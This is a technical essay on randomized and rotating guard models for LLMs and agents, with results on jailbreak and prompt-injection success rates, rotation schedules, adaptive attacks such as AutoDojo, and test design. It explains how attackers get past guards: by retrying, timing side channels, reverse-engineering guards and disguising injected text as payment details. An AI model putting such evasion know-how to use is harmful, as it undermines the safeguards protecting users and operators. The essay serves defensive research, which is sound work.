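Few researchers work on moving targets. Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Agentic Security*, sorted 92 papers that propose or evaluate defenses for agents, meaning language models that act through tools. They put 5.4% of the papers, or about five, under moving-target defense, which they call the least explored category, while 53.3% use a second model as a monitor. One of the three moving-target examples they cite is about decoys and traps, which don't require moving anything.

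Attack success rates against individual guards give a rough estimate of how well a randomly drawn guard would work. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) reports how often five attacks succeeded when each of three guards, labeled LG, WG and XG, screened the same model's answers. The chance that a single try at an attack gets past a randomly drawn guard is the average of that attack's success rates against the three guards.

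| Guard | Average over the five attacks, one try | Most successful attack, one try |
|---|---|---|
| Always LG | 12.4% | 35.3% |
| Always WG | 9.6% | 15.5% |
| Always XG | 49.2% | 62.3% |
| LG or WG, equal odds (calculated) | 11.0% | 25.4% |
| Any of the three, equal odds (calculated) | 23.7% | 34.0% |

With these three guards, the defender does best by using WG every time rather than picking a guard at random. SeqBreak, the strongest attack on WG, succeeded even more often against the other two guards, so any chance of drawing one of them helps the attacker. The same is true for the second model the study protected, where SeqBreak succeeded 30% of the time against WG, 74% against LG and 86% against XG.

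The study also shows that retries help attackers get past guards that never change. SeqBreak got past WG on 15.5% of single tries, but on 65% of the harmful goals within its limit on attempts. Against LG, the figures were 35% and 97%. These guards screen answers, and the main model writes a new answer for each try, so attackers already exploit uncertainty in the outcome. Choosing the guard at random would add to that uncertainty.

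The calculation could come out differently if attackers tailored a new attack to each guard, as Nasr and colleagues did. The best attack on WG might then do badly against LG, in which case choosing between the two at random would help. Running the same attacks against every guard can't show whether this would happen, because they may not include the best attack on any of the guards.

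## Does replacing guards over time add anything?

When each request gets a random guard from a pool that never changes, attackers can study the pool indefinitely. Rotation is meant to limit the time they have to do this. Operators can cycle through a fixed pool, introduce guards that attackers haven't seen, or update a guard after an attack gets through.

### Three days of work against a weekly change

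Suppose the operator changes the guard every Monday, and an attacker needs three days to find a wording that gets past an unfamiliar one. If each week brings a new guard, the attacker can't get through on three days out of seven, or 43% of the time. If the guard changes every $T$ days and the attacker needs $d$ days, the share of time they spend shut out is

$$\min\!\left(\frac{d}{T},\,1\right).$$

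Now suppose the operator has only four guards and uses them in turn. The attacker loses three days in each of the first four weeks. From the fifth week on, they have a saved wording that beats each guard, so they need at most four attempts to get past whichever one is active.

Switching guards more often doesn't make a recycled pool harder to break. If the operator switched among the four guards every day, the attacker could work on each one whenever it was in use and would still finish after 12 days of work. Breaking a recycled pool of $N$ guards takes the attacker $N\times d$ days of work in total, whatever the schedule.

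| What the operator does | Days shut out, weeks 1–4 | Days shut out, weeks 5–8 |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps one guard | 3 | 0 |
| Recycles four guards, one a week | 12 | 0 |
| Brings in a new guard every week | 12 | 12 |
| Brings in a new guard every week, but last week's wording has a 60% chance of beating it | 6.6 | 4.8 |
| Brings in a new guard every week, but one wording beats them all | 3 | 0 |

The last row is the floor from section 6, because a weakness that all the guards share remains after every replacement. Attackers can also collect old wordings and try them on each new guard. If each wording independently has a 20% chance of working on it, an attacker with ten of them has an 89% chance that at least one works.

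The three-day figure is invented but not unreasonable. Anthropic's testers needed an average of 27 hours, or between three and four working days, to find a universal jailbreak, although in that time they also had to get past the main model's own training.

Rotating guards does little to stop an attacker who wants a single answer and can wait for a guard they can get past. It does more against continuing misuse and against those who copy other people's jailbreaks, because a jailbreak that works today may fail once the guard changes.

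### Replacing a pool after 1,000 queries

In *Morphence*, Amich and Eshete (2021) tested replacing whole pools of image classifiers. They argued that once an attacker has worked out a finite set of models, the system becomes "a sitting target", which also applies to the recycled pool above.

Morphence makes ten variants of one classifier. It adds random noise to each variant's weights, then trains each one further on its own altered version of the training images to recover the lost accuracy. Some variants also go through adversarial training. All ten classify each image, and the system returns the most confident answer. After 1,000 queries it discards the pool and switches to another from a stock of five that Amich and Eshete prepared in advance.

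Against three attacks on a set of handwritten digits, Morphence was on average about 55% more accurate than a single adversarially trained model. On CIFAR-10 it did about as well as that model against two attacks and about 41% better against a third. The comparison doesn't separate the effect of renewing the pool from the other effects of using ten models. The gradient attacks had full access only to the original classifier, not to the ten variants that answered the queries, so an attacker who knew the current pool would probably have done better. Amich and Eshete argue that the random noise makes a pool hard to reproduce. Relying on that is reasonable if the pool is replaced before attackers can learn enough from their queries.

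The speed of replacement depends on how fast the operator can make pools. If $K$ pools are in stock, each query takes $T_q$ seconds and making a pool takes $T_n$ seconds, Amich and Eshete require the query budget $Q$ to satisfy

$$K\,Q\,T_q>T_n,$$

so that the stock never runs out before a new pool is ready. But at the smallest budget this allows, the system uses up the whole stock in the time it takes to make one pool. In the long run, nobody can retire pools faster than they make them. A chat service with a million requests a day and a budget of 1,000 would need a new pool every 86 seconds. Amich, Kaboudi and Eshete (2022), in *Morphence-2.0*, kept the budget and added a detector that sends unusual-looking images to the adversarially trained models.

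Rashid and Such (2023), in *Effectiveness of Moving Target Defenses for Adversarial Attacks in ML-based Malware Detection*, tested Morphence and three similar defenses on a different task, detecting malware. Morphence gave the same answer to the same file until its budget ran out, and a malicious file that got past it once got past it on all 100 repeats. They could also estimate the budget from outside, which would let an attacker finish before the change.

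Attackers often wouldn't need to know it. In the tests where they saw only the verdicts, they broke most of the defenses with fewer than 150 queries on average. If each pool lasts for 1,000 queries, an attacker who needs 150 to break it is blocked for 15% of its life. Morphence did somewhat better than the other three when attackers had few queries, but attackers with enough queries and some knowledge of the training data could get past it as well.

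Two of the other defenses hardly changed. One made new models only when the system was idle, and the other was supposed to choose among several models but always chose the same one. Rashid and Such recommend that the timing of changes shouldn't depend on users' activity alone, and that pools should mix different kinds of model. Morphence doesn't follow the second recommendation, because it derives every model from one original.

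### Updating a guard after an attack

An operator who responds to attacks can use the same arithmetic. Suppose the operator notices a successful attack $r$ days after it starts working, and immediately installs an update that forces the attacker to start again. The attacker is then shut out for a share of the time equal to

$$\frac{d}{d+r}.$$

With $d=3$, responding within a day shuts the attacker out 75% of the time, and responding after four days does as well as the weekly schedule. If the response takes 30 days, the share falls to 9%. An attack that gets past a guard produces no refusal, so the operator may never notice it. That is a reason to also change guards on a schedule, as a backstop.

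Recent systems automate the response to new attacks. In *AdaptiveGuard*, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2025) showed that a fixed guard can do badly on unfamiliar attacks. Llama Guard blocked 72% of 100 plainly worded harmful requests, but only 12% to 50% of the same requests in disguise, depending on which of three disguises was used. Their own guard, a small language model with 137 million parameters, measures how far each prompt is from its training prompts. If the distance is large, the system treats the prompt as a possible new attack and trains on it, adjusting only a small set of added parameters so that the guard doesn't forget what it knew.

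Yang and colleagues tested this on ten known types of jailbreak. They gave the guard example prompts one at a time and, as it learned, tested it on 50 other prompts of the same type. The guard reached its best catch rate after a median of two examples, and after 38 in the slowest case. Its F1 score on ordinary prompts, which combines missed attacks and false alarms, stayed at about 85%. Versions of the guard that received no updates didn't improve.

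These are easy conditions for learning. Prompts of one type often share a template, so two examples may be enough to recognize the rest. Nobody tried to design an attack against the updated guard, and the examples were all real attacks. The reported precision and recall imply that the detector wrongly marked about 3.5% of ordinary prompts as unfamiliar. If one request in 1,000 is an attack, the detector would mark about 35 ordinary prompts for each attack, and a guard that learned to block everything marked would mostly learn to block ordinary prompts.

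*CAITLYN* (Liang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) defends agents against prompt injection with a library of detection rules, some written as short programs and others as instructions to a language model. When an attack gets through, a language model writes a candidate rule. The system accepts the rule only if it catches enough attacks and does not flag a set of harmless texts.

The main result comes from a new set of attacks that existing defenses mostly missed. The system wrote four new rules, which cut the attack success rate on three agents from 77–79.5% to 38.5–39.5%. That test seems to count the same attacks the system used to write the rules. A stricter test gave the system nine families of attack one after another and held out 100 cases for evaluation. Detection of those cases rose from 16% to 30%, while the false positive rate stayed at 1.6%. When the system received the missed attacks from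 all nine families at once, it couldn't write any acceptable rules.

Liang and colleagues also tested an attacker who could read the four new rules and had five tries to reword each blocked attack. Of 113 attacks, 50 contained text that the attacker couldn't change without giving up the goal. The attacker got 38 of the other 63 through. Another update caught all 38, but the false positive rate rose from 0.4% to 2.0%. Every false positive rate they report on those harmless texts is a multiple of 0.4%, which suggests there were about 250, so the rise may be from one blocked text to five. They didn't give the attacker another five tries against the updated rules.

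A guard can also learn from attacks through scheduled updates. *LiSA* (2026) describes a guard whose underlying model stays fixed while the operator periodically updates its memory of past mistakes from users' reports. Some reports are wrong, so the system applies a broad rule only when enough evidence supports it.

### Is the gain from learning or from change?

A replacement guard can look better than the old one even when it is not. Suppose two guards each miss 20% of an attacker's wordings, with the 60% overlap from section 6. If the operator replaces the first guard with the second and replays the wordings that the first missed, the second blocks 40% of them. Replacing the second with the first would give the same result. Attacks collected from the old guard's failures are the ones it handles worst, so replaying them makes any replacement look better than it is.

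The two systems above pass a fairer test. Yang and colleagues chose the attack types in advance and measured catch rates on prompts the guard hadn't seen. Liang and colleagues did the same in their nine-family test, and their system only adds rules, so an update can't make it miss attacks it already caught. Both systems' gains come from learning about the attacks, and would remain even if the attacker knew the date of every update.

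Neither study replaced a guard with an equally good one that hadn't learned from the attacks, so neither measured the value of change alone. The rewording test gives a hint, though. An attacker who could read the new rules needed only five tries to get a third of the blocked attacks through, when the change ought to have taken days of work to overcome. An attacker who can't read the rules would need longer, and whether a replacement schedule is worth having depends on how much longer. Nobody has measured $d$ for a series of replacement guards.

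### What the operator has to supply

Weekly replacement requires 52 new configurations a year. New thresholds and prompts add too little variety to produce that many (section 6), so many of them would need new models, which cost the most to train or buy.

The operator also has to validate every configuration before using it. *Persona Guardrail* (2026) sets out a procedure for guards that protect agents. The operator edits a copy of the policy, never the version in use. The new version must meet fixed standards for security, usefulness, reliability and speed on examples that were not used to write it. It then runs in shadow mode, judging a sample of real traffic while the old version still makes the decisions. Shadow mode suits rotation well because an attacker learns nothing from a guard whose verdicts have no effect.

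The checks take a lot of data. To be 95% confident that a guard's false positive rate is at most 0.05%, an operator would need to test it on about 6,000 harmless requests without it blocking any. Most of that work can be automated, but a weekly schedule leaves seven days to build a guard, set its threshold, test it and fix any problems. Skipping a step could let in a guard weaker than the one it replaces, which an attacker might break in one day instead of three.

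Hiding which guard is active does little to protect a recycled pool, because an attacker with copies of the guards can identify the active one from a few borderline questions, as section 5 explained. A new guard must itself stay secret until it goes into service. If it leaks three days early, an attacker can do all the work in advance and get through on the first morning. A stock of unused guards, like Morphence's five pools, keeps replacements on schedule but leaves more guards that could be stolen.

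Even without a leak, a guard becomes less secret as people use it. Yao, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Black-Box Guardrail Reverse-Engineering Attack*, found that outsiders can closely imitate the guards of commercial chatbots using only the chatbots' answers, and suggested changing guard policies over time. Changing the policy makes an imitation wrong only about the requests that the new policy treats differently. An operator who still wants to forbid the same things can decide borderline requests differently, but the old imitation will stay accurate for most requests.

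## What does randomness cost, and how should it be tested?

A randomized guard can annoy harmless users even if it blocks no more of their requests than a fixed one. Suppose one guard in a pool of four blocks a harmless question, and the operator draws a new guard for each request. The user gets a refusal a quarter of the time. A user willing to resend the question once gets an answer 94% of the time, so users soon learn to resend refused questions.

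### Harmless users get inconsistent answers

Suppose each of the four guards blocks 500 of a million harmless requests, and no two guards block the same one. A fixed guard blocks the same 500 requests however often users resend them. Choosing a guard at random for each request also blocks about 500, but each of those would pass the other three guards, so three-quarters of them get through on the first resend. A user with a single question is better off with the random draw, because a retry usually works.

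Random selection is harder on people who ask similar questions every day. A nurse whose questions trip one guard in four is refused about a quarter of the time, with no visible reason. If the operator suspends accounts after three blocks, she reaches the limit after 12 such requests on average. Her retries also look like an attacker's, so resending a blocked request is weaker evidence of an attack.

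*Metric-Fair Classifier Derandomization* (2022) counts this inconsistency as unfair, because the same person may get different treatment on each attempt. Tying the draw to the account removes that problem, but a quarter of accounts would then never get an answer to the question, while colleagues on other accounts always would.

*Lessons from Contextual Bandit Learning in a Customer Support Bot* (Karampatziakis, Kochman and colleagues, 2019) describes a similar problem with Microsoft's support bot. The bot varied its replies at random to learn which ones helped, but users expected the same question to get the same reply. The team therefore computed the random choice from the user's ID and the question. Later, the ID began to arrive empty for a large share of the data, which distorted the team's offline results. In a guard, the same fault would make the random choice depend only on the text,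 so other users could easily reuse a successful jailbreak. Harmless users would not notice the fault.

The inconsistency may also affect some users more than others. *Algorithmic Arbitrariness in Content Moderation* (2024) found that the arbitrariness of moderation decisions varies with the demographic group the content targets. If guards disagree more often about posts on one religion than on another, people who write about the first will see more unexplained refusals. An operator can check for this by measuring how often the guards disagree on harmless requests on each topic.

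### What the operator pays for

Each configuration needs its own safety and false-positive tests. Checking one guard's false positive rate takes about 6,000 harmless requests (section 8), so a pool of eight needs about 48,000 guard runs, although all eight can use the same requests. The runs take little work compared with examining failures, adjusting thresholds and repeating the tests whenever a model changes.

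Testing only the pool's average would miss a bad configuration. If seven guards have a false positive rate of 0.01% and the eighth has 0.3%, the average is about 0.046%, which meets a limit of 0.05%. But if each account were randomly assigned one guard and kept it, one user in eight would face six times the permitted rate.

The cost of hosting randomized guards depends on how much traffic the service gets. Xu and colleagues found that Llama Guard added about 636 tokens and 0.82 seconds per request, and took 15.3 gigabytes of memory. Picking one of eight such guards at random for each request adds the same tokens and delay, but the operator has to keep all eight loaded, which takes about 123 gigabytes. A service with enough traffic to need eight copies of one guard would use that much memory anyway. A service with little traffic would pay for machines that are mostly idle, unless its guards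 differ only in their prompts and thresholds and can share one model.

Guards that run at different speeds can also reveal which one was drawn. A guard that reads the main model's internal activity added 3.23 seconds in the same tests. If a pool contained both this guard and the faster one, an attacker could often tell from the delay which had checked a request. The delay wouldn't reveal the next draw, but the attacker could use it to sort refusals by guard and work on each guard separately. The operator could hold every reply until the slower guard would have finished, which would add about 2.4 seconds whenever the faster one was drawn.

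### Explaining a decision afterwards

A customer may ask why the service blocked a request on Monday and answered the same one on Tuesday. To explain the difference, the operator needs a log of the configuration and its version, the score, the threshold and the verdict for each request.

The log should also contain the probability of the draw, as it did for Microsoft's bot. The operator can then estimate from old logs how different probabilities would have affected users. To see the effect of raising one guard's probability from 25% to 50%, the operator would count each of that guard's logged refusals twice and scale down those of the other guards. The estimate becomes unreliable when the new probabilities would choose a rarely drawn guard most of the time.

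Even with a full log, rerunning a guard may not reproduce its decision. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) sent 50 questions twice to each of five hosted models that choose between two answers. Four models made the same choice every time, and the fifth did so 96% of the time. The scores behind the choices were less stable. For one model, they matched exactly in only 36% of pairs, and the largest gap was 0.07. A guard that varied this much could score the same request 0.48 on one run and 0.52 on the next, which would change the verdict at a threshold of 0.5.

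*Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) found similar variation in models set to pick the most likely word every time. Only 12% to 58% of their responses repeated exactly, because the mix of requests a server processes together can change how it rounds numbers. Safety verdicts changed in 1.0% to 4.3% of cases. The operator should therefore treat the stored score and verdict as the record rather than rely on recomputing them.

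*Deterministic Decisions for High-Stakes AI* (2026), a paper on software that chooses support for students, argues that only a deterministic decision path gives auditors a complete and reproducible trail. The random draw itself can meet this standard if the operator computes it from a secret key and a request number, because anyone with the key can then repeat the calculation and get the same configuration. The operator could change the key daily and give auditors the old keys, which no longer help an attacker.

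Auditors would have a reason to check that an operator chooses guards at the stated odds. *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* (2020) proves that when a published randomized classifier is more accurate than any fixed one, its owner can do better still by secretly using a different classifier. A guard's operator might also be tempted to favor the cheapest guard. If four guards are supposed to have equal odds, each should appear in about 2,500 of 10,000 logged requests, and a count more than about 90 above or below that would be suspicious. *Strategic Classification with Randomised Classifiers* (2025) warns that existing regulations may limit randomization in certain fields, so some operators may not be allowed to use it at all.

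### Why a fixed list of attacks misleads

The tester should play the attacker from section 1, who knows the pool and its odds and designs attacks against them. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured how much adapting the attack matters against ten defenses for prompt injection. Its program starts with known attacks and ranks them by how often they succeed. A language model studies the ranking, guesses why some attacks failed and writes a new attack. The program repeats this for six rounds.

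The program receives only the number of successes, not which defense it faces. Each attack also has to work for different users, whose requests all lead an agent to read the same planted text. The main test covered 389 combinations of a user's request and an attacker's goal. The table gives the results for agents running on GPT-4o-mini, a small and fairly old model.

| Defense | What it does | Fixed attack succeeds | Adaptive attack succeeds | User tasks completed with no attack |
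|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 58.6% | 52.4% | 66.7% |
| Reminder | Warns the agent about instructions in outside text | 39.3% | 40.4% | 68.4% |
| Spotlighting | Marks outside text with separators | 51.7% | 46.8% | 59.6% |
| PromptGuard | Removes suspicious sentences | 54.2% | 49.4% | 63.2% |
| PIGuard | Removes suspicious sentences | 0.0% | 28.0% | 43.9% |
| ProtectAI | Removes suspicious sentences | 7.2% | 15.4% | 47.4% |
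| DataFilter | Uses a language model to remove instructions | 12.6% | 33.4% | 64.9% |
| Progent | Limits the tools the agent may use | 8.2% | 7.7% | 63.2% |
| DRIFT | Checks each action against a plan | 2.6% | 6.4% | 49.1% |
| CaMeL | Plans from the user's request alone and restricts where tool inputs come from | 0.0% | 0.0% | 26.3% |
| ROPE | Blocks sensitive tool inputs that come from outside text | 6.4% | 4.4% | 59.6% |

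PIGuard blocked every fixed attack, but 28.0% of adaptive attacks succeeded against it. PIGuard removed the fixed attack's obvious command to the agent. In one successful adaptive attack, the text looked like ordinary payment details on a bill, so PIGuard passed it unchanged. An operator choosing among the four classifiers and filters by their results on the fixed attack would have picked PIGuard, but ProtectAI did better against adaptive attacks.

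The defenses that restrict the agent's actions resisted attacks better, though some stopped the agent from doing much of its work. CaMeL blocked every attack, but the agent completed only 26.3% of its ordinary tasks, compared with 66.7% without a defense. PIGuard and ProtectAI also lowered task completion by about 20 percentage points, because they removed harmless text that the agent needed.

Against several weak defenses, the fixed attack succeeded more often than the adaptive one. Ma and colleagues required their program to produce a new text, even when one of its starting attacks worked better. A real attacker could use the starting attack instead, so the higher of the two success rates is the better estimate of the danger.

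The choice of main model also matters. PIGuard let through only 0.8% of adaptive attacks on Claude Haiku 4.5, but only 1.8% succeeded on that model with no defense. A test therefore has to include the model without a guard. If the model resists nearly every attack by itself, the test provides little evidence about the guard.

Ma and colleagues didn't test a random draw. Drawing PIGuard, ProtectAI or DataFilter with equal odds would have let through an average of 6.6% of the fixed attacks, more than PIGuard alone. For attacks adapted to each filter, the average is 25.6%, compared with 15.4% for ProtectAI alone. A single text written against the draw might succeed less than 25.6% of the time, because the attacker wouldn't know which filter would check it. The program could measure this without modification, since it already scores each text by its successes over several requests.

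### Four success rates instead of one

Xu and colleagues found that 20 of 28 earlier benchmarks, frameworks and surveys judged jailbreaks by attack success rate alone. For a randomized guard, that rate depends heavily on what the tester counts as a success. Suppose a tester has one wording for each of 100 harmful goals, and the operator picks one of four guards at random, with equal odds. Forty wordings pass no guard, 30 pass one, 20 pass two and 10 pass all four. The weakest guard lets 40 of the 100 wordings through.

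| What the tester counts | Success rate | Whom it describes |
|---|---|---|
| Success on the first try | 27.5% | An attacker with one chance |
| At least one success in ten tries | 58% | An attacker who can resend |
| Ten successes in ten tries | 10% | People who copy a jailbreak and expect it to work |
| Success against the weakest guard | 40% | An attacker whose account always gets that guard |

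All four figures describe the same guards and wordings, so a paper that reports only one can make the defense look almost six times better or worse. The ten-out-of-ten count uses the strict rule from section 3. For the last row, the tester should also build new attacks against the weakest guard, since wordings designed for the whole pool may not be the best against that guard.

Guards without internal randomness need only one run per wording (section 5), but the main model needs repeated trials. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) ran 876 harmful prompts on a small Llama model under 20 combinations of random seed and temperature, and 32% of the prompts got a different verdict at least once. Without repeated trials with a fixed guard and with no guard, this variation can be mistaken for an effect of the draw.

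*JevOut* (2026), a study of how added context changes the choices of a decision model, offers a good procedure for repeats. It selected 100 of its 312 successful cases before any repeat results were available and replaced none afterwards. It then made ten new calls per tested input, bypassing the stored answers and recording connection errors separately. Both precautions matter for guards because a stored answer would repeat the first verdict and make a randomized guard look fixed, and counting a connection error as a refusal would make the guard look stronger.

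Xu and colleagues measure an attack's repeatability differently, by the standard deviation of its results over ten attempts. An attack that fails all ten times gets the same perfect score of zero as one that succeeds all ten times, so the number of successes is more useful.

### What to compare the random draw with

If a randomized pool beats some older guard, the new guards may simply be better. Lucas and colleagues recommend that anyone who proposes a randomized defense also test a version without the randomness, which FlexLLM's designers failed to do for their best setting and prompt. For a pool of guards, the tester needs three comparisons:

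- the best single guard, used for every request
- all the guards run together, blocking a request if any of them flags it
- all the guards run together, blocking a request if their average score is too high

The tester should set the thresholds so that every option has the same false positive rate, since running all the guards would otherwise block more harmless requests. Every option should also use the same compute. Running four guards takes four times as much compute as drawing one, so the tester could compare a draw among four large guards with four guards a quarter of the size run together. The best single guard should be as large as the ones in the draw. If any of the three alternatives does as well as the draw in this comparison, the randomness isn't worth its drawbacks.

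Each option needs attacks built against it. Giving the attacker the same number of queries against each option can favor the random draw, because its noise slows the search. The tester should instead continue until extra queries stop helping. Ma and colleagues found that the attack success rate against PIGuard rose from 26.0% after two rounds to 30.8% after 12. On travel tasks, most of the gain came after the sixth round, so a six-round test would have missed it.

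Lucas and colleagues also suggest a way to check whether the search is working. They tried a grid of points along a few directions in which an image could change, and compared the results with those of a gradient attack. On an undefended classifier, the gradient attack with ten restarts found every image known to be vulnerable. On a classifier whose defense hid the gradients, it found 86% and the grid found 95%, which shows that the defense had made the weaknesses harder to find without removing them.

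For a similar check on text, a tester could take a jailbreak and choose ten words that each have one substitute. Running all 1,024 resulting versions through eight guards takes 8,192 runs. The tester then knows the exact pass probability of every version and can see whether an automated search against the randomly drawn guards finds the version most likely to pass. If it doesn't, a low success rate in the main test may only mean that the search was weak.

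### How many tries a test needs

Suppose a tester makes $n$ independent tries and none succeeds. The true success rate $p$ could still be above zero. The highest rate that the result allows at 95% confidence is the one that would produce $n$ failures in a row 5% of the time:

$$(1-p)^n=0.05,\qquad p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

If 300 tries produce no success, the upper limit on the attacker's success rate is about 1% per try. An attacker with a 1% chance on each independent try would still have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 tries. Lowering the limit to 0.1% takes about 3,000 tries without a success.

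The tries must be independent. Sending 30 wordings ten times each gives 300 tries but tests only 30 wordings. If none of them passes any guard, the share of wordings that can pass could still be as high as 9.5%. When guards always score a text the same way, the tester learns more from new wordings than from repeats.

In the AutoDojo results, CaMeL's zero successful attacks in 389 cases would allow a true rate of up to 0.8% if the cases were independent. The uncertainty is larger because the cases combine 57 user requests with 21 attacker goals, so they aren't independent. Ma and colleagues report no margins of error, but a simple calculation gives about 4.5 points either side of PIGuard's 28.0%, which is still far from zero. Progent's drop from 8.2% to 7.7% is a difference of two cases, too few to show an improvement.

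Comparing two defenses also takes about 220 tries against each to tell a success rate of 5% from one of 10%, by the formula from section 5 for comparing two wordings. A tester who runs only 50 against each could easily mistake luck for a gain from the random draw.

More tries can't make up for a poor choice of attacks, because an attacker keeps the wording that works best rather than sending a random sample. If one wording in 1,000 gets past every guard in the pool, a test of 300 random wordings has a 74% chance of missing all of them. An attacker with a program that writes thousands of wordings would probably find one, and could then use it every time.
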